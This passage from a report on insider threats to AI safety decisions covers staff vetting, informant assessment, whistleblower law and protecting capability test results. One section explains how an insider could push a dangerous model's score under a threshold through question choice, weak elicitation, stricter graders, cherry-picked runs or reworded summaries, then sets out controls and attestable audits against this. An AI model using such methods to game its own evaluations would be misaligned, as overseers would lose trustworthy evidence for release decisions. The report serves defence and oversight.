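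Staff also need to protect the accounts they use for these conversations. A physical security key is a small device that approves a login only on the genuine website. It would block the kind of fake sign-in that TA419 used, provided that the account did not also accept a weaker login method. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends this type of login. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. This is stronger evidence than most of these measures have, although it is one company's report of its own success and not a controlled trial.

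### Vetting people who handle safety evidence

Identity checks establish who a person is, but someone who passes them can still work for an attacker. A developer can look more closely at people whose jobs would let them change or hide evidence about a model. The map of evidence behind each decision shows which people these are. In the running example, they include the five employees who can edit the test results, the contractor's staff who keep the trial records, and the administrators who control both sets of files. An assistant who decides which messages reach the chief executive may also belong in this group.

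For these jobs, staff can confirm qualifications and previous employment directly, speak to former managers, and ask about conflicts of interest, including shares in rival companies, outside jobs, and bets on AI events. A candidate who owns a rival's shares may be honest, and could sell them or take a different job. Staff should ask again every year, because conflicts can appear after someone starts work.

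The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022), by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, recommends background checks and attention to warning signs from the hiring stage onward. It draws on an analysis of more than 3,000 incidents. This large sample includes only discovered cases, and those insiders may have been more careless than the ones nobody caught. Background checks can also reveal only past conduct, such as a lie about a degree, so they can't detect that someone will accept a bribe next year.

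Some security advisers would go further, according to Huxiu, and check people's finances and social lives or even give them lie-detector tests. In 2003 the US National Research Council illustrated the problem with lie detectors by imagining a workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A less sensitive test would fail only about 40 innocent people, but eight spies would pass. US law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants.

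The same arithmetic applies to any weak warning sign, including debt and foreign travel. Staff can use such a sign to decide what to ask more about, but it does not justify treating someone as a suspect.

Executives need the same scrutiny, because they can approve a release and people hesitate to question them. Eric O'Neill, who used to work in counterintelligence at the FBI, told Fortune that warning signs of manipulation include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive matters, and requests to meet influential colleagues. He also said that by the time anyone raises a concern, the executive may be too attached to listen. Huxiu adds that security teams generally have no power to overrule executives. A developer can let its security chief go directly to the board, so that an executive cannot simply dismiss a concern about a new friend.

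### Putting the pieces together

Suppose a new member of the evaluation team asks for a laptop to go to a different address. The personnel department knows about the request, IT staff have noticed a remote-control program on the laptop, and the team's manager has noticed that the employee never turns on a camera. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they justify asking the employee to come to the office, which nobody will do unless personnel, IT and the manager share what they know.

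An insider-risk programme gives them a way to share such information. The CERT guide recommends a formal programme that involves people from across the organisation, and CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. For an AI developer, the core members would be security, personnel and legal staff. Someone who understands the safety tests should join any case involving those tests, because a security investigator might not know which altered file could change a release.

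OpenAI appears to be organising its work this way. Huxiu describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator who would work with personnel, legal and IT staff, and with the police if necessary. The job requires at least eight years' experience, while a similar one in early 2024 required three.

The team should agree on how to respond when it finds an impostor. It will usually need to cut off the person's access before confronting them, save the relevant records, and list every piece of safety evidence the person could have affected. Other controls should limit what one insider can change, but staff may still need to repeat some tests. Legal and security staff should also prepare for retaliation. Greig reports an FBI warning that North Korean workers have threatened to leak company data, and that their paid helpers have made threats in person against companies that removed them.

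The team can also make honest employees less likely to cause harm. Someone who has typed a password into a fake page may hide the mistake if the usual response is punishment, which gives an attacker longer to use the account. A 2016 study by CERT researchers found fewer insider incidents at organisations where employees felt supported. The survey was small and could not show which caused which, but supporting employees takes little effort and is worth doing.

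### Nationality, privacy and dissent

Keeping certain nationalities away from sensitive work, as some people will want to do after an arrest like the one at OpenAI, would be unfair to many honest people, and AI developers depend heavily on researchers from abroad. It would also be a poor defence against the North Korean schemes. The false applicants use American identities and pay Americans to help them, so an employer that checked only foreigners would miss these applicants.

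A foreign government may have more ways to put pressure on employees who are its citizens, for instance by threatening their relatives. Ignoring this would leave those employees without help, so a developer should offer confidential support to anyone who faces pressure from any government, company or criminal. It can then base its checks on the job and apply the same ones to everyone who does it. US law forbids employers from demanding extra proof of the right to work because of someone's national origin or citizenship, so legal staff should review any exception that export rules seem to require.

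Protecting privacy is harder because monitoring catches impostors. KnowBe4 had to monitor its laptops to find the malicious software. But a developer can closely monitor the systems that hold test results without monitoring employees' personal messages or private social media accounts. It should tell staff what it records, who can see the records and when it will delete them. Investigators who want more information should have to give a specific reason in writing and get approval from legal staff. These limits would occasionally slow down a justified investigation.

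*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an accusation that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to strong protections against insiders. Boguslaw, writing in The American Prospect, criticises the company for increasing its "threat monitoring of domestic opponents". Both accounts are hostile, but their concerns are compatible, because a company could watch its critics closely and still fail to notice an insider altering a test log.

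Heavy surveillance could make safety decisions worse if it frightened employees into silence. The investigators who look for impostors may also look for leaks, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI fired three researchers after a leak investigation. An evaluator who has seen colleagues fired this way may hesitate to tell anyone that a dangerous model's score looks too low.

A developer can reduce this danger by forbidding its insider-risk team to open a case because someone has criticised a release, signed a petition or contacted a regulator. It should keep its whistleblower channel separate so that investigators cannot see who has used it. Each year, an outside reviewer with access to both sets of records could check whether people who raised safety concerns were more likely to be investigated. If investigators had opened cases on 2% of all staff but 10% of those who had raised concerns, the company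 would need to explain the difference.

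## Judging people who offer inside information

An AI developer may hear from people who say they have seen a hidden danger, a concealed test result or a competitor's secret project. These informants can be who they claim to be and still make false claims. An identity check might confirm that a caller works for a rival developer, but not that the rival is hiding a dangerous model. The developer can make the mistake of believing informants too readily or of refusing to believe them at all, and American intelligence agencies have done both.

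### Curveball and Nosenko

In early 2000 an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, began giving German intelligence invented accounts of truck-mounted factories that made biological weapons. German intelligence passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed about 100 reports on them. In October 2002 American agencies told policymakers that Iraq had such factories, and attributed this to "multiple sensitive sources". Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations in February 2003.

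Nobody at the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officers thought of themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who mostly looked at whether the factories he described were technically possible. When the analysts called him "credible", they apparently meant only that his story was plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted him. The Germans had said he would not speak to Americans and knew no English, but an American officer who met him in May 2000 found he spoke it very well.

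Some evidence against the story was available before the war. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the trucks supposedly took, and two foreign intelligence services pointed this out in 2001. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss any photograph that contradicted him.

The other three sources on mobile factories were weak too, and each had supplied only one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw that source's report, so analysts used it again and it ended up in Powell's speech. Several CIA officers also doubted Curveball, but their criticism became milder as it moved up the agency, and there is no evidence that anyone passed it on to Powell.

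After the invasion, investigators found Curveball's former supervisors, who said their office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. He had also described seeing an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. Before the war, the Americans could not easily have interviewed his supervisors, but the Americans could have told Powell that almost everything depended on one man whose access they had never confirmed.

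The CIA made the opposite mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who began giving it information in 1962 and defected in early 1964, less than three months after President Kennedy's assassination. Nosenko said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This seemed suspiciously convenient. An earlier defector had warned that the KGB would send impostors, and Nosenko had lied about his rank. CIA officers decided he was a plant and confined him for more than three years, partly in a specially built cell. Before they gave him a lie-detector test, they had already planned to tell him he had failed.

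In March 1964 a CIA memo dismissed Nosenko's information as almost worthless. A later memo said this was wrong, and that only three people in the agency's clandestine service had the experience to judge it. Nobody had asked them. Meanwhile, the FBI had developed a list of espionage cases from his leads. Officers who distrusted him replied that the KGB would give up true secrets to make a bigger lie believable, so he seemed more dangerous to them when his information was more useful.

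Starting in 1967, different officers reviewed the case and concluded that Nosenko was a real defector. The CIA accepted this, released him and later hired him as a consultant. Some of his original interrogators never agreed, and in 1979 a congressional committee concluded that he had lied about Oswald. The CIA and the committee could both be right, since a real defector can lie about a particular subject.

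The CIA should have asked qualified people to assess what Nosenko said, and it needed to establish what Curveball could have seen. In both cases, the people in charge also needed to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### How the Washington Post exposed a false accuser

On November 9, 2017, The Washington Post published an allegation that Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with a 14-year-old girl; Moore denied it. A woman emailed the paper the next morning and later claimed that Moore had made her pregnant in 1992, when she was 15. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017), which reprints the Post's account, describes how reporters tested what she told them.

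| What the woman said | What reporters did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| She had lived in Alabama for only one summer, as a teenager | Looked at her phone number | It had an Alabama area code |
| She worked for a lending company in New York State | Called the company | Nobody with her name worked there |
| She wanted to come forward after hearing other women's accounts | Searched for her name online | A fundraising page said she was taking a job in "the conservative media movement" |
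| Nothing yet about the page, which could have belonged to someone else | Compared its donors with public records | One donor had the same name as her daughter |
| The job was at the Daily Caller, a news site, but it fell through | Asked the site's executive editor | Neither he nor the other top editors he asked had interviewed her |
| She was not working with any group that targets journalists | Went to the office of Project Veritas, which secretly records journalists | She walked in |

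The area code is weak evidence because people keep their numbers when they move. The call to her supposed employer was more useful, and the fundraising page was more useful still once a reporter had connected it to her family. Reporters had made the call and found the page by the day after their first meeting with her, so a developer with a deadline could make similar checks.

The Post also told her it would check her story, asked for documents, and refused to promise that an article would make Moore lose, although she asked repeatedly. An informant who wants a developer to promise to withdraw a model before seeing any evidence deserves similar caution. But a frightened employee might also want to know whether speaking up would achieve anything.

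The woman had tried this elsewhere. Student Press Law Center's *The woman who tried to sting The Washington Post* (2017) says she had also lied to its writer, who recognised her from the Post's report. Developers could warn one another about proven impostors, but they should not circulate the names of people whose claims they only doubt.

### Why demeanour is a poor guide

None of these checks depended on whether the woman looked nervous. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else.

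If 100 people approached a developer and ten of them were lying, staff with average judgment would catch about five of the liars and wrongly reject about 35 honest people. Many of the studies used students with little at stake, so a liar with more at stake might be easier to spot. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, as most whistleblowers do.

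In 2023 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published nine studies in which people who relied on intuition judged statements at about chance level. People did consistently better when told to consider only how detailed each statement was. This is useful in a laboratory, but analysts trusted Curveball partly because he gave so much technical detail. A liar with time to prepare can invent plenty of detail, and can now use a language model to produce more.

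Maria Hartwig and colleagues reported a more practical method in 2006. They trained Swedish police recruits to let a suspect in a staged theft tell the whole story before revealing the evidence. The trained recruits judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained recruits. Liars who did not know what evidence the interviewer had were more likely to contradict it. Although this was one small experiment, the method costs nothing. It works only if the interviewer already has facts to compare with the story.

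### Testing what an informant says

Eight days before the planned release in the running example, a stranger contacts the developer through an encrypted messaging service. The stranger claims to work for the contractor that tested novices with and without the model. The contractor's report covers 40 people, 20 of whom used the model. The stranger says that 26 people used it and that the contractor left out the six who did best. If so, the model may be more dangerous than the chief executive believes.

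1. Staff should separate the claim from the person by writing it as a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "The contractor left out six people who used the model." NATO's intelligence grading system gives a source a letter from A to F for reliability and gives the information a separate number from 1 to 6. A stranger gets an F, which means that nobody can yet judge their reliability. It does not mean that they are lying.

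2. Staff should then establish what access the person had. Someone who handled the records knows more than someone who heard about them at lunch. Staff can ask what the stranger saw directly, when, and which parts are guesses.

3. The next questions should produce details that staff can check, such as the dates of the sessions or the names of files. Staff shouldn't reveal what they already know. In this case the developer's own logs should show how many of the contractor's test accounts used the model. Staff should agree before looking that 26 would support the claim and 20 would count against it.

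4. Staff need a source that does not depend on the stranger. They can ask the contractor for its recruitment and payment records, which should list everyone who took part. A second anonymous message saying the same thing is not enough, because the same person may have sent both.

5. Staff should protect the stranger's identity from the first message. One person can keep any identifying details while colleagues work only from the claim. The request to the contractor should cover everybody's records, because asking about six missing people would reveal that someone had talked.

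The logs contain 26 accounts. This confirms that the report leaves people out, but not that the contractor was hiding anything, since the six people excluded might have broken the trial's rules. Staff can now ask the contractor how it chose whom to exclude and recalculate the result with everyone included.

A claim about a rival's secret model is harder to test because the developer cannot search the rival's logs. The developer can still ask what access the informant has and compare the claim with outside estimates of the rival's computing power. If the informant offers confidential files, staff should speak to a lawyer before opening them, because the rival might sue. If staff cannot confirm the claim, the rule on unconfirmed claims about rivals applies, and they should not weaken safeguards because of it.

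### When the screen silences a real warning

Someone with a true warning may have seen a test result for only ten seconds, may misremember the date and may refuse to give a name. A demanding screen could easily reject this person while passing a well-prepared liar. The CIA's treatment of Nosenko may also have put off other potential defectors, although the evidence is unclear. A later CIA study found that people disagreed about how the treatment had affected other possible operations, but there was not enough time to investigate the question properly.

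People who speak up in the AI industry already take a risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. The company backed down after press coverage.

A developer can reduce the danger by having its own staff do most of the checking. If someone reports that a safeguard fails, staff should test it before asking for the informant's name or motive. They should explain the process at the start and tell the informant that an honest mistake will not lead to punishment. It also makes sense to require a second person's agreement before closing a report as false, and to record a claim that nobody could check as "unresolved". With these measures, staff would test more false reports. That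 seems acceptable when a test takes an hour, but a developer may need to ask for more evidence before it starts a two-month laboratory trial.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful models. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, these developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports having reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or rival companies, so someone who told a competitor about a hidden model could not rely on this protection.

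The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes several gaps. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Other employees are protected when they report a violation of the law, but contractors generally have no protection. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

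The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit might deter companies better. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the person who made each report a monthly update, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, someone could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished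 them.

These rules may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws.

In the European Union, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can report violations of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People who made these reports had no automatic protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive until August 2, 2026, when it was due to start covering them, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some countries might be late. The directive is broader than California's law because it protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees.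 But according to AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, the protection applies to people whose contracts are under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco might be able to report without being protected.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals in August. Other AI bills were also moving slowly, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11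 had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Checking an anonymous report without unmasking its author

Legal protection is of limited use if checking a report reveals who sent it. The best starting point is a two-way channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives each person a secure inbox where they can send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. A developer can set up a similar inbox, and should have someone outside the reporter's chain of command run it.

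Details that are harmless separately may identify a source when combined. A tip that draws on both a report read by 200 employees and a meeting attended by 30 might have come from only four people. Before sharing a tip, whoever runs the inbox for tips should work out how many people could know everything in it, and remove details until that group is large enough to hide the source. They should also reword the message, because its style could identify the writer. Investigators can then check the claim against evidence that many people could have seen.

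A reporter who has a document may be able to prove they have it without sending it. They can send its hash, a short string computed from the file, and the person who runs the inbox can check that it matches the hash of the company's copy. But some companies give each employee a slightly different copy to trace leaks, and the hash of such a copy could identify the reporter. Investigators should find out whether the company does this before asking for a hash.

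An investigation can also expose the person who prompted it. If an informant says that the result of one jailbreak test is false and investigators repeat only that test, the evaluation team will realize that somebody has complained. Investigators can instead repeat ten tests, including the suspicious one, as part of a routine audit. This works best if the company already runs such audits at irregular times.

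Sometimes it matters whether the reporter really works on the team. An outside lawyer could check the reporter's identity and tell the developer only that the reporter had access to the records. The reporter would need to trust the lawyer, so this check should be optional. If the reporter refuses, investigators can still test the claim.

Fake informants may also use the channel, perhaps to learn how investigators work. Monthly updates should therefore describe progress and any action taken, but not which evidence staff found convincing. Whoever reads a report must also be able to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that a government office must be able to test a claim that a model could help make biological weapons, and reports that California's attorney general is hiring an AI expert. A developer already has such experts, but the one who best understands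 a test may be the person the report accuses, so the developer should have a qualified outsider ready to review the report instead.

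## Protecting test results between the test and the decision

The contractor in the running example left six people out of its report but forged nothing. A developer's own staff also decide which results to count whenever they test a model, and most of those decisions are legitimate. But an impostor, a bribed employee or a manager desperate for a release could make them dishonestly, and the score that reaches the chief executive would still come from a real test.

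### Where one person can change the result

Suppose the model would score 130 in a fair test, above the danger threshold of 120, and someone on the evaluation team wants the chief executive to see a lower number.

The simplest way to lower the model's score is to pick more of the 200 questions from the parts of laboratory planning where it is weak. A reviewer should ask which tests the team considered and rejected, and whether it set the threshold with these questions in mind.

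Testers also decide how hard to try. Bringing out a model's full ability, called *elicitation*, can involve giving it software tools, time to reason and several attempts at each question. A tester can skip some of this and still truthfully report that the model failed. Safeguards can also hide an ability. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic therefore used a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards in a virology trial. The reviewer needs to know whether a determined user would have tried harder than the testers did.

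When the answers are graded, marking only 11 correct answers wrong lowers the score from 130 to 119. If a language model does the grading, one person can get the same effect by making its instructions slightly stricter. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue employee could corrupt evaluations or automated graders, and that this sabotage may be hard to detect.

Scores also vary by chance, so a dishonest tester can run a test several times and report only the score they want. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put 500 questions to the same small model on three computer set-ups. It got between 48.6% and 52.6% right, and they attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A model just above the threshold may therefore fall below it on some runs. If 30% of runs fall below the threshold, a tester who makes five runs has an 83% chance of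 getting at least one low score to report.

Finally, the summary can misrepresent the results. A writer can truthfully report that the model did not reach the threshold without a search tool, but omit that it did with one. A writer can also turn "we found no evidence of danger" into "the model is safe", which is a much stronger claim. The reviewer should compare the summary with the testers' own notes and ask the testers whether they would have worded it that way.

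### The Boeing 737 MAX

A summary can also mislead because the product has changed since it was written. Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of its existing 737. Two separate groups at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to assess it. One decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need.

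Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally meant sessions in a full flight simulator. More extensive simulator practice could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*.

The aircraft's larger engines made its nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that passengers would not normally experience. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing staff told the training group that MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, so MCAS could activate at nearly all the aircraft's flying speeds, including those around takeoff and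 landing. According to Boeing's agreement with the Department of Justice (2021), the company told the FAA's airworthiness staff about this change but did not tell the training group.

In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, relying partly on the old description. That November Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, was using a simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A week later Boeing proposed deleting MCAS from the group's draft report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and Forkner repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, required Level B training. Neither the report nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS.

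The training group learned how widely MCAS could activate only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. The FAA required simulator training when it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. That requirement followed two disasters and a redesign, so it does not prove that the training group would have required simulators in 2016.

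In the 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deliberately concealed the change and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Forkner was the only employee to face criminal charges. A jury acquitted him on all counts on March 23, 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

The evidence about what Forkner knew was mixed, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. A senior engineer testified that he had confirmed the wider range to Forkner in a phone call, but the defence answered that nobody had a record of the call. A Boeing test pilot testified that the simulator incident was a glitch, and Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that gave the old range. One juror, quoted by Flying, suggested that what happened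 was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication."

The case against Boeing itself lasted longer. In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that the company had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 under a deal in which Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. The victims' families tried to overturn the dismissal, but an appeals court ruled against them in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case.

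Boeing was dealing with a regulator, whereas most AI safety decisions happen inside one company. A single faulty sensor could also set off MCAS, which was a more direct cause of the crashes than missing information. But whether Forkner lied or was never told about the change, the training group relied on a description of an earlier design. An AI developer could make the same mistake if engineers gave a model new tools after its capability assessment and told the security team but not the evaluators. Each approval should name the exact version and settings that staff tested. If either changes, the approval should lapse until the evaluators have reviewed the change.

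### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In May 2026, a California court heard conflicting accounts of a safety review at OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing the company, and several witnesses testified about the honesty of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, another senior executive. AI Directory reports that Kwon's account did not match Altman's and that she sent the model to the safety board anyway. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member,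 made a similar accusation and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Musk's lawyer went further and argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. That is hard to reconcile with Murati's account. An expert on nonprofit governance told the court that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer's account was true.

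Two earlier disputes concerned GPT-4. In winter 2022 Altman told the board of directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book. Microsoft also released GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls this one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

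Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, Fortune (2026) reported. Murati described her own criticism as "completely management related". OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI, his AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers also got a former employee who had testified about the release in India to agree that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

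The public accounts don't establish whether Altman lied about the legal advice or misunderstood it. Other developers can learn more from Murati, who checked when she heard that someone else had granted an exemption. A developer can make this check routine by requiring whoever grants an exemption to send it directly to the safety board in writing.

### What each control stops

Developers can protect test results with controls borrowed from accounting, medicine and computing. There is little published evidence on how well these controls work for AI, so the case for them rests mostly on their use in those fields and on how many people would have to cooperate to defeat them.

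| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Different people run, grade and approve the test | A tester marks their own work | A weak test that everyone accepts |
| Two people approve any change to the test's settings | One person quietly makes the test easier or harder | A change that the second person approves without reading |
| Staff fix the plan in advance | Someone picks the tests or runs after seeing the scores | A plan designed to mislead from the start |
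| A tamper-evident log records every run | Someone edits or deletes a result | A run on a computer outside the system |
| Outsiders repeat the test | Staff inside the company agree on a false result | Anything the outsiders lack the time or access to find |
| Testers report directly to the decision-maker | A manager rewords the findings | A warning that testers are too frightened to give |

The first control is what accountants call *separation of duties*. The grader should not know what score the company hopes for, and a second grader should re-mark a random sample without seeing the first grades. If someone had altered 11 of the 200 answers, a sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Detecting the tampering would still require the second grader to disagree with the first and someone to investigate why.

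The second is the *two-person rule*, which the US military uses for work on nuclear weapons. Software companies have a milder version, in which a second programmer must approve each change. For a capability assessment, the rule should cover changes to the questions, the grading instructions, the model's tools and the number of attempts. The rule works only if the second person understands each change and has time to read it. When a test breaks at night, the developer could let one person repair it, as long as a colleague reviews the repair the next morning.

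Some evidence from medicine supports fixing plans in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, whose researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things in medicine also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

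An evaluation team's plan should list the tests, the number of runs, how staff will combine the scores, and what would justify discarding a run. If the team discovers halfway through that the plan is flawed, it can change the plan, provided it reports the result under both the old version and the new one.

A *tamper-evident log* lets others detect changes, though it does not prevent them. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters the record of run 3, its hash no longer matches the copy stored with run 4. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as an auditor. It should also record each run as soon as the run starts. Otherwise, a tester could stop an unwelcome run and leave no record of it. Comparing the log with the team's use of computing power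 may reveal runs made outside the software.

Outsiders need the same version of the model and enough time to bring out its abilities. Delaney and colleagues note that METR, an independent evaluator, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Outsiders should also choose some of their own questions, because repeating a badly designed test produces the same misleading score.

The 2021 agreement also required Boeing to let the officials running its anti-fraud programme report directly to independent monitors such as internal audit or the board. An AI developer could give the lead tester ten minutes at the approval meeting. It could also attach to the summary a page that managers cannot edit, showing how many runs the team planned, made and discarded, every score, and any objections from the testers.

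A small developer may not have enough people for all six controls. It could start with a written plan and the page of scores, which take perhaps a day to prepare, and ask someone from another team to re-mark a sample.

### Attestable audits

A developer's log is less useful to outsiders who do not trust the developer. Schnabl and colleagues propose the *attestable audit*, which uses secure hardware to prove which test ran on which model. The test takes place in a trusted execution environment, a shielded area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it or interfere. It works like this:

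1. The hardware measures the software in the shielded area and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor check that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and grading code. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The software runs the test and produces a single overall result.
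4. The hardware signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When people use the model later, their software can check that it is the one that took the test.

This would make it much harder for a developer to test one model and release another, or to edit the score afterwards. It would also catch mix-ups between versions.

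The prototype is far from able to test a leading model. It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud service. It processed fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The researchers expect secure graphics chips to reduce the cost difference to perhaps fivefold, but large models need several chips, and the researchers noted in 2025 that secure ones could not yet work together.

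Compressing the model could matter more than the cost. The compressed model in the shielded area answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while a fuller version on the graphics chip answered 58.9%, partly because the two could handle different amounts of text at once. On the 200-question test, a gap that size would be 15 answers, enough to bring a score of 130 below the threshold without anyone cheating.

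Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. Running the audit on hardware from different makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation proves only which test ran. If a dishonest employee chose weak questions or allowed the model only one attempt, the hardware would still sign the reassuring score. It also doesn't control how the summary is worded. And because only the overall result comes out, a reviewer cannot check the individual answers for anything odd.

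### What developers are known to use

OpenAI chooses its warning scores before testing, which is a simple form of fixed plan. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews results that other staff produced, and its pilot with four outside assessors could also provide repeat tests.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had expanded its use of two-person authorisation for access to model weights. That protects the weights from theft, but it would not stop someone from changing a test's grading instructions. The published frameworks contain little about who may change a test or what happens to discarded runs, and there is no public sign that any leading developer relies on attestable audits in its release decisions.

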